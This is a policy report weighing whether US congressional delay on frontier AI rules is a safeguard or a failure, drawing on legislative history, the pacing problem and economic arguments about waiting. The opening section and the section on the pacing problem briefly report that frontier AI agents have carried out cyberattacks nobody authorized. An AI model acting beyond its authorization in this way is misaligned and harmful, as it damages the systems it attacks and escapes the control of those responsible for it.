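# Is legislative slowness on frontier AI a safeguard or a failure?

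## What the question asks and where the law stands

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), people in late 2024 knew AI best for simple tasks such as looking up information and generating images. Frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own, write their own internal code, and have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized.

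Over the same period, the US Congress has enacted no statute that sets general rules for frontier developers. Legislative slowness here means a long interval between a problem coming before a legislature and a statute on it taking effect. People disagree about whether this slowness has done harm. The Congressional Research Service described the two main camps in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report for members of Congress. Supporters of broad federal rules expect them to reduce legal uncertainty and raise public trust in AI. Opponents argue that the industry already takes steps to regulate itself, and that new rules would stifle innovation while foreign competition is accelerating. Other analysts consider the choice between regulation and innovation a false one and favor narrower, more flexible measures.

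### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which goes to a committee. The committee may amend the bill and send it on, or take no action. The full chamber may then vote on it, and if it passes, the other chamber must pass the same text. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, shows the vast majority of AI bills still in committee or waiting for a vote in the second chamber.

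Two further rules make delay more likely. Most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so a narrow majority usually cannot act alone. Every unfinished bill also lapses when a two-year Congress ends. The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill the 119th has not passed by then.

### Slowness and moratoriums

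Congress can be slow in three ways. It may pass no statute, pass one years after members first proposed legislation, or pass one but postpone the date its duties begin, which is called a phase-in. Unlike having no statute, a phase-in gives companies and regulators a fixed date to prepare for.

The three can also add up. The SAFE AI Act, a draft that three House members put forward in December 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called time the draft's biggest problem. Even if Congress enacted it in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, most of the duties would not begin until July 2028, more than three years after the end of a Congress whose members had introduced bills to evaluate AI systems and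 create a regulator for them.

A moratorium on state AI laws is something else. A slow Congress leaves the states free to act. A moratorium is itself a federal statute, and it forbids the states to legislate or to enforce what they have already enacted. (Politicians also use the word for a pause in AI development, which is a separate proposal.)

In 2025 the House passed such a ban, a ten-year moratorium, as part of a large budget bill. According to Duffy's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, it would have effectively stopped states from enforcing many existing and proposed AI laws, including rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Senate Republicans reworked it to fit their chamber's rules, requiring states that wanted a share of a $42 billion federal broadband program to give up enforcing their AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1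 to strike the provision. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits the amendment to Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. It lists among the moratorium's opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

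The rest of the budget bill moved quickly. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, the House agreed 218 to 214 on July 3, and President Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Congress can therefore finish a contested bill within days when one party stays united and a special budget procedure removes the need for 60 Senate votes, but AI legislation has had neither advantage.

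Both sides of the moratorium fight said they wanted a national law. Backers argued that a patchwork of state rules would make compliance harder, and IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that the trade association TechNet thought a pause would help Congress build its own framework. Cantwell said that striking the moratorium would let senators work on a national framework together. Seventeen months later, there was still no national framework. If the moratorium had survived, federal slowness would have left much of the country with no enforceable AI-specific rules, state or federal, so the harm from federal delay depends a good deal on whether the states remain free to act.

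A federal bill can also preempt state law, meaning displace it, while putting something in its place. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 combined preemption with federal measures (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Its critics disliked this exchange. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, offered the states no federal safety rules in return.

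### The federal record to December 2026

Congress has passed some laws that mention AI, though it is often said to have passed none. The Congressional Research Service searched for bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since the 115th Congress, which opened in 2017, and found hundreds, fewer than 30 of which had been enacted by May 2025. The Brennan Center counted more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress, none of which became law. Its tracker is narrower, covering proposals that would, for example, restrict high-risk AI, require evaluations or labels, create a regulator, or order a study with a view to regulation.

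Nearly half of those enactments were AI provisions in spending or defense laws. The broadest law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a coordinating office and two committees and directed federal science agencies to support research. None of the laws gave an agency broad authority to regulate AI. Congress has legislated on AI fairly often, but mostly on the government's own research and use of the technology.

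The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow law that Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes publishing sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives online platforms 48 hours after notice to remove them. It was the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe dated August 3, 2026. Two other bills on the list had passed one chamber. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of explicit forgeries sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, and a children's online safety package with rules for chatbots passed the House in June. All three measures address concrete harms that legislators and voters can picture, and none deals with the dangers peculiar to the most capable models.

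Bills closer to that subject made some progress in the summer of 2026. In late June the House Science Committee approved a measure to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's existing AI standards office (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It was one of eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer, none of which had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

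By then, Congress's chance to act before the November midterm elections was essentially gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

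Procedure was not the only obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had settled on a plan and no bill had a critical mass of support. Johnson said AI companies "can self-police", and Trump held that the government already had ample power over them. Both men were defending a decision not to legislate. The Senate's majority leader, John Thune, was closer to wanting a law but lacking agreement on one, and was still working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

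By early December there were three major proposals on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act draft, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had been enacted, and all three will have to start over in the new Congress, when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members of both parties already preparing for the change.

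Other legislatures have moved faster. By late April 2025, American state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI in that year's sessions, and some states now have laws on frontier developers. The European Union has enacted its AI Act, a broad statute that sorts AI systems by risk and sets different duties for each category.

### The claim to be tested

The House Democrats who wanted to postpone the recess granted that reasonable people differ on how to regulate AI, but added, "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The two questions are hard to separate, because whether Congress should have acted depends on what it would have passed.

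In this report, slowness is a safeguard if delay led to better expected results than the statute that would probably have passed, and a failure if it led to worse ones. "Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, judged on what people could have known at the time. Neither a year without a catastrophe nor a single bad incident is therefore enough, alone, to show whether Congress was right to wait. "Delay" covers everything that happens during the wait, including state laws, court cases, executive action and company promises, as well as the chance of a later federal statute.

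Two other comparisons are common, and they lead to different answers. One is between delay and an ideal statute, which would impose the right duties, be well drafted and take effect at the right time. The other is between delay and never having a federal statute.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on what delay is compared with. Suppose that never having a federal statute scores 0 and an ideal statute passed today scores 10. If delay leaves an even chance of either a decent later law worth 6 or no law at all, its expected value is 3. Delay is then much worse than the ideal statute but better than never having one. Whether it is better than the statute that would probably have passed depends on how good that statute was. Delay was a failure if that statute was worth 5, but a safeguard if it was a weak law worth 1, perhaps because it displaced stronger state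 rules.

The ideal statute is a useful standard for judging how well legislators did their work, but it was never available, and almost any real conduct looks bad beside it. Comparing delay with never legislating can make delay look too good, because it counts the benefit of a later law that may not arrive. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that it will. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote of the industry's money in politics. If Massie is right, the even chance in the example falls to zero, and delay is worth no more than never legislating. For anyone who expects a later federal law to do harm, delay is worse than never legislating, since it only postpones the damage.

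The remaining comparison is with the statute that would probably have passed. It is the fair comparison, but also the hardest to make, because the likely statute changed over time. In mid-2025, the broadest AI measure to have passed either chamber was apparently the moratorium on state laws. Anyone who values those laws should count the moratorium's defeat as a benefit of congressional disagreement, though the 99 to 1 vote against it suggests that it was not close to passing in the end.

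In the summer of 2026, the best candidate for a federal statute was the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July 23 version would have required transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with the heaviest oversight on the largest developers. It would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Even this bill lacked the votes. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had already found Democrats split between compromise and sweeping rules. Trump's opposition further limited which bills could pass, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any statute likely to pass in 2026 was therefore one that Trump would sign, and it would probably impose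 only light requirements.

Five months later, the revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrode stronger state laws. Opponents of preemption can fairly call that a gain from waiting, but the change has no legal effect until some version passes, and in the meantime the country has gone without the audits and incident reports that the July bill would have required. The bill's provisions also need to be judged separately, since a person could reasonably conclude that delay was a failure on incident reporting and a safeguard on preemption.

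## The pacing problem: the argument that law falls behind technology

People who call congressional delay a failure often start from the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond. Scholars call this the pacing problem. The idea is older than AI, and people who accept it disagree about whether legislatures should hurry or hold back.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, so controlling it is slow and expensive.

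Many later writers treat the dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's advice was broader, and they found that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest of his work. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer those whose mistakes are easy to correct. A system of many small units makes both easier than a system of a few huge ones with expensive, specialized infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on a handful of companies and very large data centers, so by this standard it is already hard to correct.

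In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the American writer Larry Downes argued that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Thierer, 2018, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*). Downes mostly welcomed the gap. Thierer, a policy analyst skeptical of precautionary regulation, traced it to three causes: new technologies build on one another, people adopt them quickly and expect more, and governments have become less able to adapt. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that lawmaking was, if anything, slowing down (cited on the pacing problem in Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*). As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none.

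Thierer regards the Collingridge dilemma as more or less the pacing problem restated, but the difference matters for Congress. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but under the Collingridge dilemma it would still not know what to put in the law.

### The argument step by step

As a case for legislation, the pacing problem has three premises and a conclusion:

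1. The capabilities of frontier AI change quickly.
2. Statutes change slowly.
3. The gap between them causes harm.
4. Legislatures should therefore act sooner.

The argument depends on its third premise more than it may seem to. Rules nearly always come after inventions, and some of the delay is deliberate. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, notes that regulators often wait until a technology has proved itself in the market, because many inventions fail and early rules for them would be wasted effort. The article uses "pacing problem" only for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". Even so, Karanai Margan doubts that waiting for AI to mature is safe, since the systems keep changing while regulators draft rules.

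### Comparing the speeds

Comparing the pace of legislation with the pace of AI requires a measure of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about 21 points in 18 months.

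Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. A rise of 21 points is about four improvements of that size. The new record was also above the earlier trend, so 21 points may be too low.

The table applies the earlier trend to three periods in the federal process. The first runs from the bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026 to the introduction of the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

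| Interval | Length | Rise in the best score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft to FRONTIER Act | 7 weeks | about 2 points |
| FRONTIER Act's introduction to December 5, 2026, still not enacted | 19 weeks | about 5 points |
| Enactment to the start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months | 21 points |

Drafting was the fastest stage. In seven weeks the sponsors turned a long draft into a narrower bill and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Reaching agreement has already taken longer than seven weeks, with no end in sight, and the phase-in would take longest of all. But legislators choose the phase-in, as the SAFE AI Act draft's exception for emergency orders shows. The second premise, that "statutes change slowly", is true of the whole process, but the wording makes the delay sound more like a fixed property of law than it is.

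Forecasts make the mismatch look worse. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties could not realistically begin before July 2028, at least six months after the forecast arrival.

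The forecast may be wrong, and its recent revision is a reason for caution. Before the November update, even the author who expected such AI soonest saw only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. A revision that large suggests fast change, which supports the first premise. It also shows how little specialists could foresee a few months earlier. If Congress had fitted a statute to the older forecast, it would already look badly timed.

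Adoption matters as well as capability, because a technology in wide use is harder to control. In *We need to address the ‘pacing problem’*, an opinion article from a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, Frazier compared how long technologies took to spread. Electricity took 30 years to reach a tenth of American households, the telephone took 25, and the internet took about five. Frazier put ChatGPT at "seemingly" five weeks, a loose figure that is hard to compare with household counts. A stronger point is that businesses that profit from a tool will pay lobbyists to protect their use of it, so each year of adoption makes regulation harder to pass.

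The premises about speed are therefore fairly well supported, but a capability index does not measure how badly the law fits the technology. A rule that names a particular test or a fixed amount of computation may work less well as the index rises, but a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours works much the same at 174 points as at 195.

### Whether the gap causes harm

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has made the most careful objection to the third premise. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she pointed out that people who say law fails to "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. Most inventions require no new law. Killing someone is murder whatever the weapon, and a new model of car is subject to the ordinary rules of the road. Courts also have to decide cases even where no statute mentions the technology involved. The judge Oliver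 Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law about churns.

On this view, trouble arises when a particular rule meets facts that its authors did not expect. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the mismatches into four kinds:

- New conduct may need a rule of its own. Nobody needed traffic laws before there was traffic.
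- It may be unclear how an old rule applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was more like a telephone call or a letter, since different rules governed the two.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected people with existing impairments, but perhaps not those whom an employer rejected because a genetic test predicted a future illness.
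- A rule may become obsolete. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but designed it around digital tapes. It did nothing about most of the copying that later took place over the internet.

Frontier AI probably raises all four. For example, AI agents have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized. Breaking into computers is already a crime, but criminal law usually depends on intent, and nobody may have intended these break-ins. A court could settle that uncertainty, but it could not easily create a standing duty for every developer to report dangerous incidents to a government office. That is a job for legislation, so Congress's delay matters much more for the reporting duty than for the question of intent.

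Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, goes further and argues that law can keep up and is often far ahead, but Bennett Moses's own history of the railroads shows that this is too optimistic as a general rule. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railroad workers accepted the risks of their job and could not sue their employer over certain injuries, partly because workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies better placed to prevent them, but the old rule gave companies little reason to buy the equipment. In 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress required safety equipment and barred railroads that lacked it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk.

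A general rule covered the railroads throughout, but it was the wrong rule, and workers died while Congress left it in place. So Bennett Moses's objection does not show that delay is harmless. It means that anyone who says delay did harm should be able to name the faulty or missing rule and the injury that followed.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests Collingridge's dilemma against four decades of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that rich democracies did better than the dilemma suggests. They allowed millions of dirty cars onto the road but later cleaned them up, partly because growing pollution made the case for control easier to win. According to the article, this kind of late correction works only if the environment is resilient enough to avoid collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

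Regulators also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where accidents are rare and hard to predict. In both industries, a fairly small number of competent operators ran the equipment, and almost everyone agreed on strict precautions. Regulation was slow and bitter when scientists discovered a new way for a familiar product to do harm, as when they found that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone.

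The article also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hard to regulate because a single name covers many different activities. Rules written for everything under that name are likely to regulate the wrong activities. Frontier AI is a narrower category, somewhat like nuclear power in that it has few developers. However, it lacks the agreement on precautions that exists for nuclear power, and a general-purpose model can do harm in many more ways than a reactor can. A statute confined to frontier developers would avoid some of the problem of regulating the wrong activities, but legislators would still lack the knowledge they need.

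The record therefore supports waiting where harm builds gradually and people can repair it. The case for early legislation is strongest where the first serious harm might be very large or permanent, because a law passed afterwards would do little good.

### What European experts expected

One common answer to the pacing problem is technology-neutral law, which regulates uses and effects rather than particular technologies. Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show its limits. A statute that requires anti-lock brakes favors one device. A maximum stopping distance is better, but it would unfairly exclude a future car that stopped slowly and protected people in some other way. A law requiring everyone to "act so as to preserve human life" would never go out of date, but it would give carmakers almost no guidance. Bennett Moses would have legislatures set broad goals and leave the details to agencies,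 which can usually change rules faster.

A European study offers some evidence on both the gap and this remedy. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements among experts rather than push them toward consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both, for a panel of 29. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

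In the first round, respondents considered whether AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Some 81 percent thought this likely or very likely, and 86 percent thought it undesirable. One expert wrote that the EU's AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. Another objected that the claim that law lags behind innovation was old and "not universally true", since regulation sets values that new technologies have to meet.

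Respondents in the second round rated what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changed. Enough resources for enforcement came first, with 84 percent calling them somewhat or very important, followed by the power to update the law through secondary rules. A technology-neutral definition of AI systems ranked lower, with 61 percent calling it important. Ojanen and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a law's durability depends more on the institutions that apply it than on clever drafting, which is close to Bennett Moses's conclusion.

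The panel was small, and its 81 percent is 18 people. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The question about speed also asked whether gaps would appear, but not how much harm they would do. The study is therefore decent evidence that European specialists accept the premises about speed, but weak evidence for the third premise.

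The AI Act's history is ambiguous. One respondent recalled that its original risk categories could not handle general-purpose models well, and that the final text dealt with those models somewhat separately. This is an example of the pacing problem, since the technology had overtaken the draft. But because the law was unfinished, its drafters could fix it before it took effect.

### One premise, two conclusions

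Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who compared ChatGPT with electricity, has used the premise that technology outpaces law to argue both for legislation and for restraint. The earlier article argued that Congress should try out new policies through temporary laws because the time for action was shrinking. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, September 2025) treats the same mismatch as a reason for restraint. It argues that legislators who hurry will get the details wrong and that their mistakes will outlast the technology they were meant for, so "doing nothing may be the best option of all".

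The change is smaller than it looks, because Dickinson and Frazier still prefer temporary laws to permanent ones. But they doubt that Congress will write the temporary ones, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Much of the disagreement between the two articles is therefore about Congress rather than AI. Dickinson (2026) takes the later position further, arguing that the future needs protection from the law because people's wonder at a new technology repeatedly turns to fear, which then produces brittle legislation.

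The case for early legislation and the case that detailed statutes are futile both need more than the claim that technology moves faster than law. Supporters of early legislation must also argue that waiting will make control much harder or allow irreversible harm, and that legislators already know enough to write something useful. Those who think detailed statutes are futile must also argue that Congress would write detailed ones and then fail to fix them. They also need another way to deal with serious harm in the meantime, such as courts, agencies or state laws.

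The premise that law falls behind technology is awkward for that last requirement, because courts are slow too. Dickinson and Frazier concede this but reply that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes. Their reply is reasonable for injuries a court can compensate afterwards, but much less so for a catastrophe.

The added premises concern particular statutes, so each side can be right about different ones. To write a detailed technical standard for testing models, legislators have to guess how those models will work several years from now, and the faster AI changes, the worse that guess is likely to be. A duty to report serious incidents requires much less foresight. It would also begin to provide knowledge of harmful effects, which Collingridge argues usually arrives only after a technology has become hard to control.

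## Two defences of slowness: filtering out bad laws and waiting to learn

There are two main reasons to think a legislature might do better by moving slowly. One is that the hurdles in the lawmaking process filter out bad laws. The other is that a legislature that waits can learn more, and then write a better law or discover that it needs none. These reasons depend on different facts. Filtering can be useful even if nobody learns anything while a bill is delayed. Waiting to learn makes sense only if Congress can act on what it learns, and the hurdles make that harder.

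### The constitutional case for hurdles

*The Federalist* is a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. Two of the essays, both from 1788, defend features that make laws harder to pass. In *The Federalist 62*, Madison defends the Senate as a second chamber whose agreement every law would need. In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton defends the president's veto.

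Hamilton thought that legislators would sometimes pass bad laws "through haste, inadvertence, or design". The more often people examine a measure, and the more those people's situations differ, the fewer of these errors should survive. A mistaken enthusiasm is much less likely to take hold of the House, the Senate and the president at the same moment and on the same subject than to take hold of each in turn.

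A power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones. Hamilton accepted this because he thought constantly changing law was the worst fault of American government, so anything that kept the law as it was would probably do more good than harm. He was willing to lose "a few good laws" to prevent "a number of bad ones". Madison also granted that the Senate's check would sometimes do damage, but he considered "the facility and excess of law-making" the greater danger.

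Madison described the effects of unstable law. People cannot follow rules that change before they have learned them. Merchants will not invest in a venture that the next legislature may ban. Each new commercial regulation also rewards "the sagacious, the enterprising and the moneyed few", who can work out its consequences before everyone else.

The essays contain two separate arguments. The first is that repeated examination should improve the mix of laws that pass, because bad bills are more likely than good ones to fail it. The second is that stability is a reason to want fewer changes of any quality. The second argument is weaker for frontier AI, where Congress has no general rules to keep changing. A long wait for rules can also discourage Madison's merchant. *Wait and see investment options under policy uncertainty* (Stokey, 2016) models companies that expect a single tax change but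 do not know how large it will be. If they expect to find out fairly soon, they delay irreversible investments, then invest in a burst once the uncertainty ends. The model is about taxes, but a pending AI statute with unknown requirements creates the same kind of uncertainty.

### When a hurdle improves the law

Suppose that members of Congress introduce ten bills. Six would each do 10 units of good and four would each do 10 units of harm, so passing all ten would do a net 20 units of good. A hurdle that stops half of the good bills and half of the bad ones leaves three good laws and two bad ones, which do a net 10 units of good. The hurdle has prevented two bad laws but left the country worse off than if all ten had passed. If four of the bills were good and six were bad, passing all ten would do a net 20 units of harm, and the same hurdle would reduce that to 10.

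A hurdle that stops good and bad bills at the same rate therefore helps only if the average bill does net harm. If *g* is the share of good bills, *b* the benefit of each good one and *c* the harm from each bad one, this means that (1 − *g*)*c* is greater than *gb*. If the average bill does net good, a hurdle helps only if it stops bad bills at a higher rate than good ones. In the example with six good bills, the rate for bad bills must be more than one and a half times the rate for good ones.

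Hamilton's claim that preventing a number of bad laws makes up for losing a few good ones depends on how many there are of each. He supports it with general reasoning about the repeated examination of bills and does not count any laws. His claim could hold for state legislatures in the 1780s but not for AI bills in 2026.

For anyone who thinks the moratorium on state AI laws was a bad idea, its defeat in the Senate is a good example of a legislative hurdle filtering out a bad proposal. The House had passed the moratorium and the Senate rejected it, much as Madison would have hoped a second chamber would. But the senators did this by voting on the provision itself, and most AI bills never get a vote.

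### The same hurdles protect mistakes

A repeal is also a bill, so hurdles that make laws harder to pass also make them harder to repeal. Suppose four bad laws pass in each two-year Congress and each lasts for two Congresses before legislators repeal it, so that eight are in force at any time. If new hurdles halve both the number of bad laws that pass and the rate at which legislators repeal them, only two pass in each Congress, but each lasts for four Congresses. In the long run, eight bad laws are still in force, and they are older on average.

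Those hurdles also protect good laws from foolish repeal, which Hamilton would have counted as a benefit. He praised institutions that keep things "in the same state, in which they may happen to be", but keeping the law on frontier AI the same does not stop the technology from changing. The benefit is smaller when the facts change quickly, because a law that was right when Congress passed it can become a bad one without anybody voting on it. The lack of a law can become a mistake in the same way.

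Madison saw the many "repealing, explaining and amending laws" of his time as evidence of poor judgment in earlier sessions. But for a technology that changes every few months, regular amendment would be a sign that legislators were paying attention. If a law expires on a set date, its supporters need the votes to keep it, rather than its opponents needing the votes to repeal it.

### What is holding up the AI bills

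How well the hurdles filter AI bills depends on what is stopping those bills. Reporting from autumn 2026 points to several causes, few of which have much to do with a bill's quality.

The calendar was one cause of the delay. In mid-September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the lame-duck session too, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, for a narrower bill requiring a "kill switch" that AI companies would control. Two weeks later, talks between Republicans and Democrats on a broader Senate bill had stopped. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that any markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame duck (Everett and Gold,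 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found only one AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. A crowded calendar favors short bills that few people oppose. Some of these are good, but others may avoid opposition because they do very little.

The president's opposition is closer to the hurdle that Hamilton defended. No bill on frontier AI had reached Trump's desk, but Hamilton expected the veto to work partly through anticipation, because legislators who expect one often will not try. Hamilton also imagined a president who would examine particular measures and use the veto cautiously. In September, however, Trump rejected the whole category, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Roll Call reported. Speaker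 Mike Johnson objected that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. Opposition of this kind filters bills by how much they restrict companies. That helps if strict laws are usually bad but does harm if the dangers are serious enough to warrant them, and the two sides disagree about which is true.

Johnson also has great influence over which bills reach the House floor. The eleven AI bills Saxena counted stalled before reaching it, even though committees had examined and approved them.

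Committees also compete to lead on AI. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, drew on a New York Times report about these disputes. The article described Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal to get around them with a select committee on AI that could subpoena executives. Turf disputes are likely to be worst for bills that touch many subjects, because more committees can claim them. Such disputes may hold up an overreaching bill, but they would also hold up a careful one on a general-purpose technology. Faisal concluded that turf disputes, rather than policy, were blocking a law. That goes too far, because Cruz said that senators had not agreed on the bill itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to displace state law.

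There is less direct evidence about lobbying. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that companies often seek regulation that will reduce their own risk and legal uncertainty. Rinehart's example is Meta, which supported a federal law on children's apps that would be easier to deal with than many state laws and court cases. If Rinehart is right, lobbyists will tend to support bills that replace state rules and resist bills that add to their clients' legal exposure. Such resistance could stop a bill that burdens companies for no reason, but also one that makes them pay for harm they cause.

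Of the causes of delay, disagreement about content best fits the Federalist's account. Some Democrats and safety advocates objected to preemption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and people who prefer the revised version can credit the hurdles with some of the improvement. Congress showed less sign of close examination elsewhere. Roll Call reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, even though industry leaders had just issued dire warnings about national security. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that built on one they had taken through committee in the previous Congress, at least 20 months earlier.

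Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, looked at three Senate proposals with little in common. Kennedy wanted an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Josh Hawley wanted a federal program to test advanced models. Senators expected none of them to advance. If the hurdles filtered bills by quality, such different proposals would probably have had different prospects, unless all of them were bad or unready. This is weak evidence, since most bills fail in any year, but together with the causes above it suggests that the hurdles block AI bills largely regardless of quality. In that case, the hurdles do good only if the average AI bill would do net harm. Some people believe it would, but they need to argue this from the content of the bills, because the difficulty of passing them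 is no evidence either way.

### Waiting as an investment decision

The case for waiting to learn comes from the economics of investment. Zhao's *Real Options and Environmental Economics* gives the example of a project that costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the average income of $10 a year is worth $100 today, so investing now brings an expected profit of $16.

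Now suppose that the investor can wait a year and find out which income the project will bring. If it is $5, the investor does not invest. If it is $15, the project is worth $150 and the profit is $66. An even chance of $66 a year from now is worth $30 today, so waiting is worth nearly twice as much as investing at once, even though investing at once is also profitable. Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option. The option value of waiting is what the investor gains by keeping that right until more is known, in this case $14.

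Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei applied this reasoning to legislation in 2004. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, a draft paper on when laws should take effect, list the four conditions under which their model favors delay:

- The costs of making the law are sunk, meaning that nobody can recover them if the law turns out badly.
- The legal environment is becoming more certain, so later legislators will know more.
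- The value of putting the law into effect is rising over time.
- The law would do little good immediately or in the short term.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Nobody can recover the effort spent passing a statute or the money companies spend preparing for it. A well-suited law is also likely to be worth more as AI becomes more powerful. It is less clear that uncertainty is falling, because each new model resolves some uncertainties about AI and creates others. The AI Futures Project's large revision in November shows how quickly informed opinion can change. The sharpest disagreement is over the fourth condition. Anyone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 will think some laws would do a great deal of good in the short term.

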